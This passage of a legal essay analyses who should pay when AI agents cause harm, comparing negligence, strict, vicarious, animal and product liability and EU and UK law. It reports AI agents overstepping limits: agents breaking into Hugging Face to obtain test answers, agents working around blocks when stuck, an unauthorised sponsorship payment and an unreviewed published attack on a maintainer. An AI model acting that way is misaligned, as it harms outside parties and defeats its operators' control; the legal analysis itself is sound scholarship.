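Shavell thinks the requirement that the activity be uncommon is a mistake. He argues that if one person should be strictly liable for a dangerous activity, that should not change when others take it up. He traces the rule to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938, and finds no other country that uses it. This is a strong argument for changing the law, but an American court that follows section 20 would still have to apply the requirement.

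### When careful operators pay

The traditional justification for charging an operator that did nothing wrong is that the payment is a cost of doing business and implies no blame. *Arlington Forest Associates v. Exxon Corp* (1991), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, quotes an earlier ruling that the law permits a dangerous activity but the company must "pay its way". Weil adds that liability slows an AI company down only when the expected damage approaches the benefits, which is when society should want it to slow down.

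Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability will lead a company to hold back useful capabilities, because the company pays for every harm its model causes but earns only part of the value it creates. In one example, a model teaches programming so well that a novice uses the lessons to steal from a digital wallet. Strict liability would encourage the developer to make the model a worse teacher.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would deal with this by subsidising the kinds of AI development that benefit others, and Shavell also favours combining strict liability with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for restricting a particular answer. A scheme detailed enough to change them would take much expertise to run, and Ramakrishnan thinks legislatures are unlikely to enact one.

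That reply is persuasive for a model with millions of customers, but weaker for an operator running its own tests. Ramakrishnan's example depends on someone else misusing the model. Courts already distinguish people who use dangerous things from people who sell them, and have generally refused to hold sellers strictly liable under this doctrine. OpenAI was itself using the agents when they broke into Hugging Face. The public benefit of a safety test is also easier to identify than the benefits of a general-purpose model, so a government that wanted more tests could pay for them directly.

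### Proof, activity levels and bankruptcy

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove a breach. Porcaro considers this a major advantage because judges and juries would not have to decipher the latest research to decide what a reasonable AI company would have done. Strict liability also encourages precautions that courts cannot easily assess. In Shavell's example, a construction firm may keep an old crane under negligence because a victim would struggle to prove that the firm needed a new one. A strictly liable firm will replace the crane if a new one costs less than the accidents it would prevent.

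Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier for victims to prove. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, or plainly failed to perform as safely as people could expect, a jury could infer carelessness from that alone. A court might go further and require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Lior argues similarly in Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court could infer fault without examining the software. Ramakrishnan also argues that courts can judge the people who released a model without understanding how it works inside, just as they can judge an employer that failed to train its staff without understanding neuroscience. Most of the evidence about the 2026 tests is about what people did, such as who had checked the connection and what the on-call staff advised.

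The dispute over *activity levels* is about how much of a risky activity people undertake, as opposed to how carefully they do it. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that negligence has "no purchase" when a model misbehaves in ways nobody knows how to prevent, because there is no precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at all in a place where they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Courts have likewise held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

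Ramakrishnan is right that a court can find a whole activity negligent, and one could find that AISI should have postponed its test until it had reconsidered the open connection. But courts are much less likely to rule on how many times a test should be run. If running it once was reasonable, a judge would hardly say that AISI should have stopped at 60 runs instead of 122. Strict liability would make the operator consider whether to do each additional run.

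Strict liability works badly when the potential harm is greater than everything the defendant owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three levels of precaution. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Ramakrishnan's figures, assuming the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion.

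| Precautions | Cost | Chance of the catastrophe | Cost plus the developer's expected liability | Cost plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer does best with basic precautions, although comprehensive ones are much better for society. Under negligence, a developer that meets the court's standard pays no damages. If the court would accept advanced precautions as reasonable, the developer upgrades to them because they cost it $50 million in total, compared with $60 million for basic ones.

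Ramakrishnan says that negligence would also encourage comprehensive precautions, but the figures give only limited support for that. The Hand formula would require these precautions, since the last $150 million of spending prevents $800 million of expected harm. But a purely self-interested developer would still rather take basic precautions and risk bankruptcy, at $60 million, than spend $200 million on compliance. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here only if meeting its standard costs little enough compared with what the developer stands to lose.

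Weil proposes adding *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. If there are a thousand such near misses for every catastrophe, courts can in effect charge for harms up to a thousand times larger than a company could insure. If there are only ten, the limit is ten times larger. The break-in at Hugging Face is the sort of event Weil has in mind, but a court would have to estimate how much worse it could have been. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for outrageous or reckless conduct, so unless a legislature changed that rule, the victim would still have to prove fault.

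### Monitoring as the operator's own decision

In a negligence case, a court would decide whether OpenAI should have applied its monitors to the July evaluations, whereas strict liability would leave OpenAI to make that decision itself, based on cost.

Suppose monitoring a series of tests live costs $40,000 and lowers the chance of a $10 million break-in from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The monitoring saves $60,000 in expected compensation, so a strictly liable operator would pay for it without waiting for a court or regulator to require it. The operator could also compare it with a better filter or fewer runs, and choose whichever saved the most. The operator knows its own systems better than a judge does, which is an advantage while the technology is changing quickly. But no court would explain what counts as adequate monitoring, so other operators would learn less from the case.

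The calculation also assumes that victims discover the harm and find out who caused it. Neither of the first two victims that Anthropic contacted had noticed anything. If victims trace only half of all break-ins to the operator, monitoring saves only $30,000, so the operator won't monitor. Monitoring may also increase what the operator pays, because the records that allow staff to stop an agent are also proof of what it did.

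Ramakrishnan makes a related argument that strict liability gives developers more reason to avoid gathering evidence that their models cause harm. Negligence has the same problem to a lesser degree, because a company that deliberately stays ignorant risks being found careless. Under strict liability, Anthropic would have owed damages for every break-in it found when it searched its old records in July. An operator in that position would have good reason not to look, unless a separate law required it to keep records and report what it found.

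## The agent as an employee or an animal

An employer has to pay when its delivery driver carelessly knocks someone down, even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver well. It is still liable if the driver made the decision alone, and it doesn't pay extra because it let the driver choose the route. Several writers want the law to treat an AI agent's acts as its operator's in much the same way, so that the agent's autonomy would neither excuse the operator nor add to what it owes. Others compare agents with animals, whose keepers' liability may depend on the species and on what they knew about the individual animal.

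### Bus drivers, bouncers and a grudge

An employer is vicariously liable for an injury only if an employee committed a wrong, such as negligence or trespass, within the scope of the work. If a pedestrian steps out in front of an employee who is driving carefully and has no time to stop, the employee has done nothing wrong, so the employer is not liable.

The scope of employment is harder to judge. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* describes a hypothetical worker who is moving furniture to a storage shed, stops to buy packing tape for the job and a lottery ticket for himself, and hits someone's car during the stop. Forbidding an act usually isn't enough to put it outside the scope of employment. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a bus driver pulled across a rival's bus to block it, and the company was liable even though it had told its drivers not to obstruct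 other buses. But in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who put colleagues' payroll data online, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company rather than doing its work.

Weil applies the doctrine to the Hugging Face break-in, writing in the newsletter *Transformer* that if a human employee had broken in, OpenAI "would be liable for the employee's wrongful conduct" (quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). seldo relays Weil's example of a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who handles customers too roughly but not for one who leaves the door to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were more like the rough bouncer, since they broke in to get answers to a test OpenAI had set. But Weil accepts that the law does not yet treat agents as it treats employees. Hugging Face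 is unlikely to change that, because its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said it will not sue for now.

The usual reasons for vicarious liability seem to apply to agents. A business that profits from work should pay for the injuries the work tends to cause, it can spread the cost through prices or insurance, and it can choose and restrict whoever does the work. Limiting liability to acts within the scope of employment is harder to justify for agents. The Morrisons employee had his own motives, and his victims could sue him, whereas nobody can sue an agent that departs from its task.

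### Replacing staff with software

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that a company should be as liable for an agent as it would be for a person in the same job. A company that hires writers is liable for errors in what they write, and a doctor who gives dangerously wrong advice is liable for malpractice. If no one were liable when software made the same mistakes, companies would have a reason to replace careful people with careless software. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI lawyers and doctors might then be unprofitable. This is consistent with how human practices are treated, since a practice that cannot pay for its mistakes also has to close.

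Two rulings have held companies responsible for false statements by their AI systems. In Munich, a regional court held Google directly liable for an AI search summary that wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, dates the decision to 28 May 2026 and notes that it granted an interim injunction, so it may not be final. In Canada, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly promised a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions.

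Both rulings support the view that a company cannot deny responsibility for its software, but neither relied on vicarious liability. The German court treated the summary as Google's own statement, and the Canadian tribunal found that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The law firm Jones Walker adds that the Canadian decision does not bind American courts and arose from a simple consumer dispute. A break-in is not closely comparable to either case, because it is not a statement by OpenAI.

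The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has also rejected blaming the software. Yildirim (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*, quotes him as calling the incident "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents". That could mean that the managers must answer for what the agents did, or that they did something wrong themselves. Vicarious liability covers only the first.

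*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on the managers' own decisions. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the break-in, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that inquiries into the model's behaviour could end up providing OpenAI with a defence. The employee comparison carries some of that risk because it starts with what the agent did wrong. However, a victim can usually sue an employer both for the employee's wrong and for the employer's own negligence, so one claim need not displace the other.

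### Software commits no wrong

The main technical difficulty is that software is not a legal person, so it cannot commit the wrong that an employer would answer for. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the research organisation the Institute for Law & AI, compares telling software to obey the law at present to saying that "cows should follow the law".

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that slaves in Rome were not legal persons, but their masters could be liable for business the slaves conducted. A master who had ordered a deal was fully liable. If the slave was managing a fund that the master had set aside, the master was liable only up to the value of the fund. This is a precedent for holding one party liable for another that has no legal standing, although the Roman rules concerned bargains that the other party to the deal had chosen to make.

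Requiring a wrong by the employee also stops employers from having to pay for accidents that nobody could fairly be blamed for. Suppose a client mislabels its only copy of a contract as a duplicate, and the company's file agent deletes it. A careful clerk would have deleted it too, and the company would then owe nothing. Anyone who wants to extend vicarious liability to AI agents has to find a substitute for the missing wrong or accept that operators will pay in cases like this.

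### Judging the agent as a person

The least disruptive fix is to ask whether a person who did what the agent did would have committed a wrong. LawAI calls this the "Fictive Approach" and compares it to how people can call the King of England's acts lawful or unlawful even though he may be immune from prosecution. The approach suits negligence well because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done, not on what the defendant was thinking.

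The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), a bill that Weil worked on, uses this method but places liability on the developer instead of the operator. The test is whether the AI's conduct would be negligence, an intentional civil wrong or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". The developer would not be liable if the AI had met the standard of care for people doing the same job, so the developer would owe nothing for the mislabelled contract. The bill excludes defamation, so it would not cover a case like the one in Munich.

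For wrongs that depend on a state of mind, the bill requires courts to presume that the AI had that state of mind if a person acting similarly in similar circumstances would have had it. The developer can try to rebut that presumption, but not by arguing that software has no mind. In the position of Anthropic's agents, a person whose employer had said that every target was simulated might not have intended to break into a real company, but might still have been careless to continue after seeing strong evidence that the target was real.

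The special rule applies only if the conduct did not result from negligence by the user or by an intermediary that modified the system. If it did, the victim has an ordinary negligence claim against whoever was careless. Together the two rules cover most cases, but a victim who does not know what happened during a test may have to sue everyone involved. OpenAI was both developer and user, so if it was careless in running the test, Hugging Face would have to rely on negligence rather than the special rule.

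Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored an earlier Rhode Island bill with Representative Lauren Carson, said that it "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI" (What's Up Newp, 2025). Carson introduced H 8052 on 27 February 2026, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. New York's version covers only models that cost more than $100 million and exceed a threshold of computing power, and only injuries to people who were not using the model (BillTrack50, *NY A08833*, 2025). It went to the Assembly's science and technology committee on 7 January 2026. Neither H 8052 nor the New York bill had got past committee by the end of February.

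Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that strict liability could hold back open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The Rhode Island bill partly supports the concern about open source, because it counts anyone who trains an existing model further as a developer. A small firm that adapts a free model could therefore owe damages even if it was careful.

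LawAI objects to judging agents as people mainly because the comparison may become meaningless. Agents may soon copy themselves, talk to hundreds of people at once and erase their own memories, and a jury cannot easily decide whether a person would have been careless to do the same. The approach also fails for any new law that applies only to AI, since no person could break it. Where agents are better than people, the approach seems too lenient. It would excuse an agent's mistake because a clerk would have missed that the contract was the only copy, even if the agent could easily have noticed.

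### Giving the agent duties of its own

LawAI prefers to make agents "legal actors", with legal duties but not necessarily any rights. The proposal comes from *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025), which argues that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law for the people they serve. An agent that broke into a company would then have breached its own duty. Courts could hold its operator liable for that breach under the existing doctrine, and could develop standards that fit agents instead of borrowing human ones.

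A legal duty on the agent would have no direct force, because the agent owns nothing and cannot pay, so any money would come from the operator. A legislature could get the same result by stating when operators must pay, without creating a new kind of legal actor. LawAI concedes that courts could also use the human standard for vicarious liability, but considers it simpler to give agents actual duties that work across many areas of law. That is a better reason for the proposal than the employer rule alone.

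Placing duties on agents also requires a way to tell them apart. *How to Count AIs* observes that even a "single" agent is often a group of running copies based on several models. A court would have to decide which of these breached the duty, whereas if liability attached to the operator, it would need to know only that the agents were the operator's.

### Making the operator pay regardless

The third repair drops the requirement that the agent did something wrong. Whatever an agent does counts as the operator's act, and the victim has to prove only that the agent caused the harm. This rule is simple and avoids arguments about what software knew or intended. But the operator would also have to pay for the mislabelled contract, which would leave the operator worse off than an employer whose clerk had made the same choice.

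A more ambitious version would also apply to crimes. If an offence required intent, a court would decide whether the agent had that intent and, if so, attribute it to the company. The advantage is that a prosecutor could charge OpenAI even though nobody there meant to enter Hugging Face. But having to compensate someone for an act is different from having done it deliberately. A dog's owner may have to pay for a victim's stitches, but courts don't treat the owner as having deliberately injured the victim. Attributing intent could also expose a company to punitive damages for a lapse in supervision. Prosecutors seldom charge an employer over a single crime by a junior employee, so this version goes further than the comparison with employees.

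Any approach based on intent can be hard to apply to the agents described in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), which hire people online to run physical errands. The user may have asked for something lawful, the hired person may not know that the errand is part of a crime, and software cannot have a guilty mind. Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and reserve offences that require intent for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards.

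Liability without fault also encourages evasion. An operator could run its agents through a subsidiary with no assets, or argue that whoever rented the computers was the real operator. According to seldo, Weil would require developers to carry insurance as soon as they start using a model internally. That would have covered OpenAI's tests, which took place before any release of the research model, but it would not cover operators that are not developers.

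### The defence that California abolished

California has partly adopted the idea that autonomy is no excuse. Under AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. According to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), the Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none, and the bill became law on 13 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, more than six months before the Hugging Face break-in.

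The law was mostly preventive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which the defence had succeeded and cited Air Canada as a failed attempt. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would bar defendants from presenting any evidence of how an AI had behaved. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records amendments on 2 September 2025 that clarified what defendants could still present. The final text, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, allows every other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, or that someone else was partly at fault.

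OpenAI could not defend a Californian claim by saying that its agents had acted alone. Under these exceptions, it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen agents finding unknown flaws in the package store, though much of the evidence for that would concern the agents' autonomy. Courts will also have to decide how a defendant may dispute causation without arguing that the AI acted alone. The most likely answer is that a defendant may show that something other than the AI caused the harm, or that the harm was of an unforeseeable kind, but may not use the AI's independence itself as a defence.

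AB 316 does not make an operator vicariously liable. The victim still has to prove every element of the claim, including negligence if the claim alleges it. The law therefore does not increase a careful operator's liability, though it stops careless operators from raising a defense that had never worked.

### Tigers, dogs and frightened horses

Like an AI agent, and unlike an employee, an animal makes choices but owes no legal duties and cannot be sued. Courts have never had to find that a dog committed a wrong before holding its keeper liable.

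In English law, the Animals Act 1971 divides species into dangerous and non-dangerous. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. The keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for the damage it does, however tame it is. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), decided before the Act, a trained elephant took fright at a small dog and injured people in a booth. The circus had to pay damages, although the judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow.

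For other species, strict liability depends on three conditions. The damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if it did. That likelihood must come from characteristics that are unusual in the species, or usual only at particular times or in particular circumstances. The keeper must also have known about those characteristics. The American *Restatement* similarly makes owners of wild animals strictly liable for physical harm, and owners of other animals strictly liable if they knew or had reason to know of a dangerous tendency abnormal for the animal's category. An earlier bite is the obvious proof of knowledge, but growling and snapping may be enough. Many American states have replaced this rule for dogs with statutes that make owners liable even for a first bite.

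SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) argues that the operator of an agent, like the owner of a dog, cannot use "it's never done that before" as a defense. Under the older rule for dogs, that defense does defeat strict liability, although the owner may still have been negligent. The article's better example is a four-foot fence that held a golden retriever for years but would not hold a Belgian Malinois, a much more athletic and determined breed. An owner who knows the breed and keeps the old fence is careless even before the dog does anything.

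An agent with strong hacking skills and no classifiers might be treated like a wild animal, which Weil lists beside explosives when arguing for strict liability. Most office agents would be treated more like dogs, so the operator's liability without fault would depend on what the operator knew about the agent's dangerous tendencies.

### Knowing an agent's tendencies

An operator could learn about an agent's tendencies from its own logs, the maker's test results or published reports of incidents elsewhere. A failed attempt should count as evidence of a tendency, much as a dog's growling does. The operator would also have to know about the relevant kind of danger. For example, knowing that an agent sometimes invents facts would not count as knowing that it breaks into computers.

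An employee can know something that the company's managers don't. The Animals Act counts what an employee in charge of the animal knew as the employer's knowledge. A similar rule for agents would matter in a company like OpenAI, where one team had seen the agents' message board weeks before the leaders responsible for incident response learned of it.

The Act's reference to particular circumstances may also suit agents. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something terrified several horses, which broke out of their field at night and collided with a car. Their keepers had not been negligent, but the House of Lords held them liable by three votes to two. Horses are normally calm but bolt when badly frightened, and the keepers knew this about horses in general. Some agents likewise stay within their limits until a task seems impossible, and then look for a way around those limits. An operator who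 knew this would be in much the same position as the horses' keepers.

The American rule could give the opposite result, because it requires a tendency that is abnormal for the category. If most capable agents look for a workaround when they get stuck, that behaviour is normal, and the operator is strictly liable only if a court treats the whole category like wild animals. An individual operator's knowledge of the danger would therefore count for less as the danger became more widespread.

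Copying also complicates the comparison with animals. A dog's bite is evidence only about that dog, whereas copies of a model are identical, so a break-in by one is evidence about all of them, including those that other companies run. Publishing a single incident might therefore give thousands of operators reason to know of the danger at once. But a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and harness, as OpenAI found when it repeated its test with the safeguards from its products. An operator that uses the same model with those safeguards could reasonably argue that its agent should be treated as a different animal.

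Retraining makes it harder to judge an agent by its record. SecureWorld proposes levels of supervision that depend on how an agent has behaved, from light checks for one that resembles a service dog to a muzzle for one that has nipped somebody. That works only while the agent remains the same. Makers often replace a model within months, and the new version may lose an old tendency or gain one that nobody has seen. Treating each version as a new animal would give the operator a fresh excuse with every update, but treating all versions as one animal could make the operator liable for a tendency that retraining removed. A court could reasonably presume that a known tendency has survived until the operator produces tests showing otherwise, which would also give operators a reason to test each update.

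The employee and animal comparisons both assume that someone is in charge. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, objects that corporate liability cannot reach agents without owners, and calls for an AI credit system. The Animals Act partly answers this objection, because a keeper who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until someone else takes it on. Under that rule, an operator could not end its liability by letting an agent loose. The victim would still have to find out who last ran the agent, which may be impossible if it has copied itself onto a stranger's computer.

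## The agent as a product: moving responsibility to the maker

The comparisons so far leave most of the responsibility with whoever runs the agent, but treating the agent as a product moves much of it to the maker. The argument for this is that an operator loses control over each decision it hands to the software, while the maker shaped how the software decides. The maker can also test the agent before anyone buys it and correct every copy with one update.

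Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, develops this argument in legal detail. Yao compares an operator that sets only a goal to a homeowner who hires a builder as an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the builder's methods. An agent that replaces the goal with one of its own resembles an employee on a *frolic*, a departure from work so large that the employer is no longer liable for it. In both situations, Yao would place responsibility mainly on the company that built an agent able to act without checking with the operator.

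In one real case Yao discusses, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs while he slept. He had authorised the search for a slot but not the payment, so Yao would ask whether the agent's design included a spending cap or a confirmation step.

A weakness of the comparison with a builder is that an operator decides which accounts and folders its agent can open, while a homeowner doesn't decide which of the neighbours' houses the builder has keys to.

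### Three kinds of defect

*Product liability* is the law on harm from defective products. Under American law, a product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. Gabison and Xian explain that an injured person can claim against any company in the supply chain.

A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's own design, such as one airbag that leaves the factory without its propellant. The maker is liable however careful its inspections were. Copies of software are normally identical, so an agent will rarely have this kind of defect. A corrupted copy would count, and perhaps a release that lacked a filter the maker meant to include. A claimant might also argue that the maker's published rules for a model are part of its design, so a model that breaks them has a manufacturing defect. Courts would probably resist this argument, because a fault in every copy is normally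 a design defect.

Under the American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement* on product liability, a product has a *design defect* if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The test resembles the Hand formula because it weighs the safer design's added cost and lost usefulness against the harm it would have prevented. Some states instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

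In conventional software, an expert may be able to find the line of code that deletes the wrong file and show how to correct it, but a learned system has no such line. The claimant doesn't have to find the fault inside the model, however, because the harness is also part of the product's design. Alternative designs include an agent that asks before deleting anything outside its starting folder and one that keeps deleted files for 30 days.

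Some makers already sell agents with such features. Yao points to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two programming agents that can require approval for risky technical steps, such as running a command. Given these examples, another maker would find it hard to argue that approval steps are impractical. Yao thinks agents should also stop for approval before steps with legal consequences, such as a large payment or a public accusation.

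It is harder to prove that different training would have produced a better design. New training might fix one bad tendency but introduce another, or make the agent worse at its job. However, with a learned system, unlike a crashed car, experts can run the same task hundreds of times, with and without the proposed change, and count the failures. OpenAI's repeat of its own test worked this way, although it changed the instructions and harness, not the training. To run such a test, a claimant would need access to the version that caused the harm, which the maker may have withdrawn.

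A design claim may also fail because nobody knows how to make an equally capable agent safer. If every capable agent sometimes works around a block, and no known training prevents it, the only safer design may be a less capable agent. The maker will argue that this is a different product, much as a bicycle is not an alternative design for a motorcycle, and the claim could depend on whether the court agrees.

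A *warning defect* is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable risk that instructions could have reduced. The maker of a learned system cannot list everything the system might do, but can describe the kinds of behaviour seen in testing, such as treating linked folders as the customer's own. A good warning shifts responsibility towards an operator that ignores it. Yao draws a parallel with prescription drugs, where a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor may not also have to warn the patient. But under the *Restatement*, as for machine makers in Europe, a warning does not excuse leaving out a safer design that was reasonably available, and it does not help outsiders, who never see the manual.

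These claims depend on an agent being a product. Gabison and Xian observe that software has features of both a product and a service, and that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. Harm from a service usually leads to a negligence claim. On that reasoning, greater autonomy weakens the case for strict product liability, which is a problem for the argument that autonomy should move responsibility to the maker. American courts have not settled whether an agent is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its chatbots expressed.

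### The European directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that this covers cloud services as well as installed programs, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any business activity.

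According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer, and cannot use a contract term to defeat a victim's claim. The European Parliament's summary says that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, also counts as its manufacturer. An operator that retrains an agent might therefore become a manufacturer, though one that only writes instructions for it probably would not.

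Liability is strict, but the victim must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim does not have to produce a reasonable alternative design, so a maker could be liable even if nobody had yet built a safer agent.

Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. For example, a household file agent that remembers its owner's answers might learn over a month that the owner always approves its deletions, stop asking, and then delete the family photographs. Under the old rules, the manufacturer could argue that the agent was safe when it was sold. Under the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer may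 also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a necessary security update, as long as it controls the software.

A victim may have no records to prove any of this. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler makes this point about the break-ins of 2026, in which the companies that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated event. Under the Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the maker to present it in an understandable form, which Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes as a significant change for countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

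If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can then try to prove otherwise. These rules suit learned systems because a victim can rely on what the agent did without explaining what went wrong inside the model.

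Makers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will still not allow it, while Germany largely keeps it. A maker would struggle to use it for an agent that gets around a block, now that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all published examples of this behaviour.

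The Directive allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, provided the property or data was not for professional use. Purely financial losses are excluded. ActuIA contrasts this with a warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

Hugging Face could not have used the Directive because it is a company and because the research model behind most of the damage was not on the market. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the debate about responsibility for harm during testing, before a product goes on sale. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability act to cover testing and development, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist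 allies clash over AI liability rules*.

The 27 member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many look likely to miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith found that three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, and seven had taken first steps. The other five, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain, had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished, passing its law on 8 October and publishing it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Slovakia and the Netherlands were well advanced in the summer and may also have finished. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

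In a country that is late in putting the directive into national law, a victim generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company, so the old national law continues to apply. Even in countries that have put it into law, the new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

The Directive also leaves out most operators. A tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT, to use Januschewsky's example, does not become a manufacturer and remains liable for mistakes under the existing rules. A second 2022 proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, including those against operators. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

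In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. However, the Act regulates companies without giving people harmed by a careless operator a general right to damages.

### When the car drives itself

Britain has moved responsibility from user to maker by statute, but only for vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching it or the road in order to intervene. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company called the *authorised self-driving entity*, which might be the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for ensuring that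 the vehicle continues to meet the test for authorisation. The company must be of good repute and financially sound, and the authorities can fine it or withdraw the authorisation.

While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is the *user-in-charge* and is not criminally liable for how it drives. If the car runs a red light, the authorities deal with the company.

The user-in-charge keeps the duties that don't concern driving, such as having insurance, keeping the car roadworthy, making sure that children wear seat belts, and staying sober and fit to drive. The user must also take over when the car signals them to. The car has to give notice, and once the notice period ends the user loses the immunity, even if they haven't touched the wheel.

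This immunity is only from prosecution. Under an Act of 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone who is hurt. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the maker. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to find out whether the software, a sensor or a worn tyre was to blame. An owner who doesn't install an update they know is critical to safety may lose some or all of their own cover.

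Some self-driving vehicles will have nobody in the driving seat. For those journeys, the Act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Act therefore only partly supports the argument for moving responsibility to the maker. It relieves the person in the car as the car becomes more autonomous, but gives an organisation new monitoring duties when that person is gone. The scheme is also largely untried, since the government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement all of it in the second half of 2027.

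A user-in-charge is less like the operator of an agent than the autonomy of both systems suggests. The user chooses the destination but has little control over what the car can do on the way, and the authorities have approved the car for that kind of journey. An operator can give an agent almost any task and access to almost any system, usually without anyone having certified the agent for that work.

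### What the operator still controls

If responsibility passed to the maker as autonomy increased, an operator could reduce its liability by switching off the approval step. Yao avoids this by treating the change to autonomous mode as the operator's decision. An operator that knowingly makes this change may bear more of the fault, provided the maker explained the risk and offered a real chance to review the agent's actions.

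Yao applies this to an incident from February 2026, in which a programming agent reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The operator had let the agent write blog posts without review. Yao would ask how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether the operator ignored warning signs. He would still allow a court to hold the maker primarily liable for a design that let the agent publish such an attack unreviewed. Each party is therefore responsible for the autonomy it introduced, which is more sensible than placing all of the responsibility on one of them.

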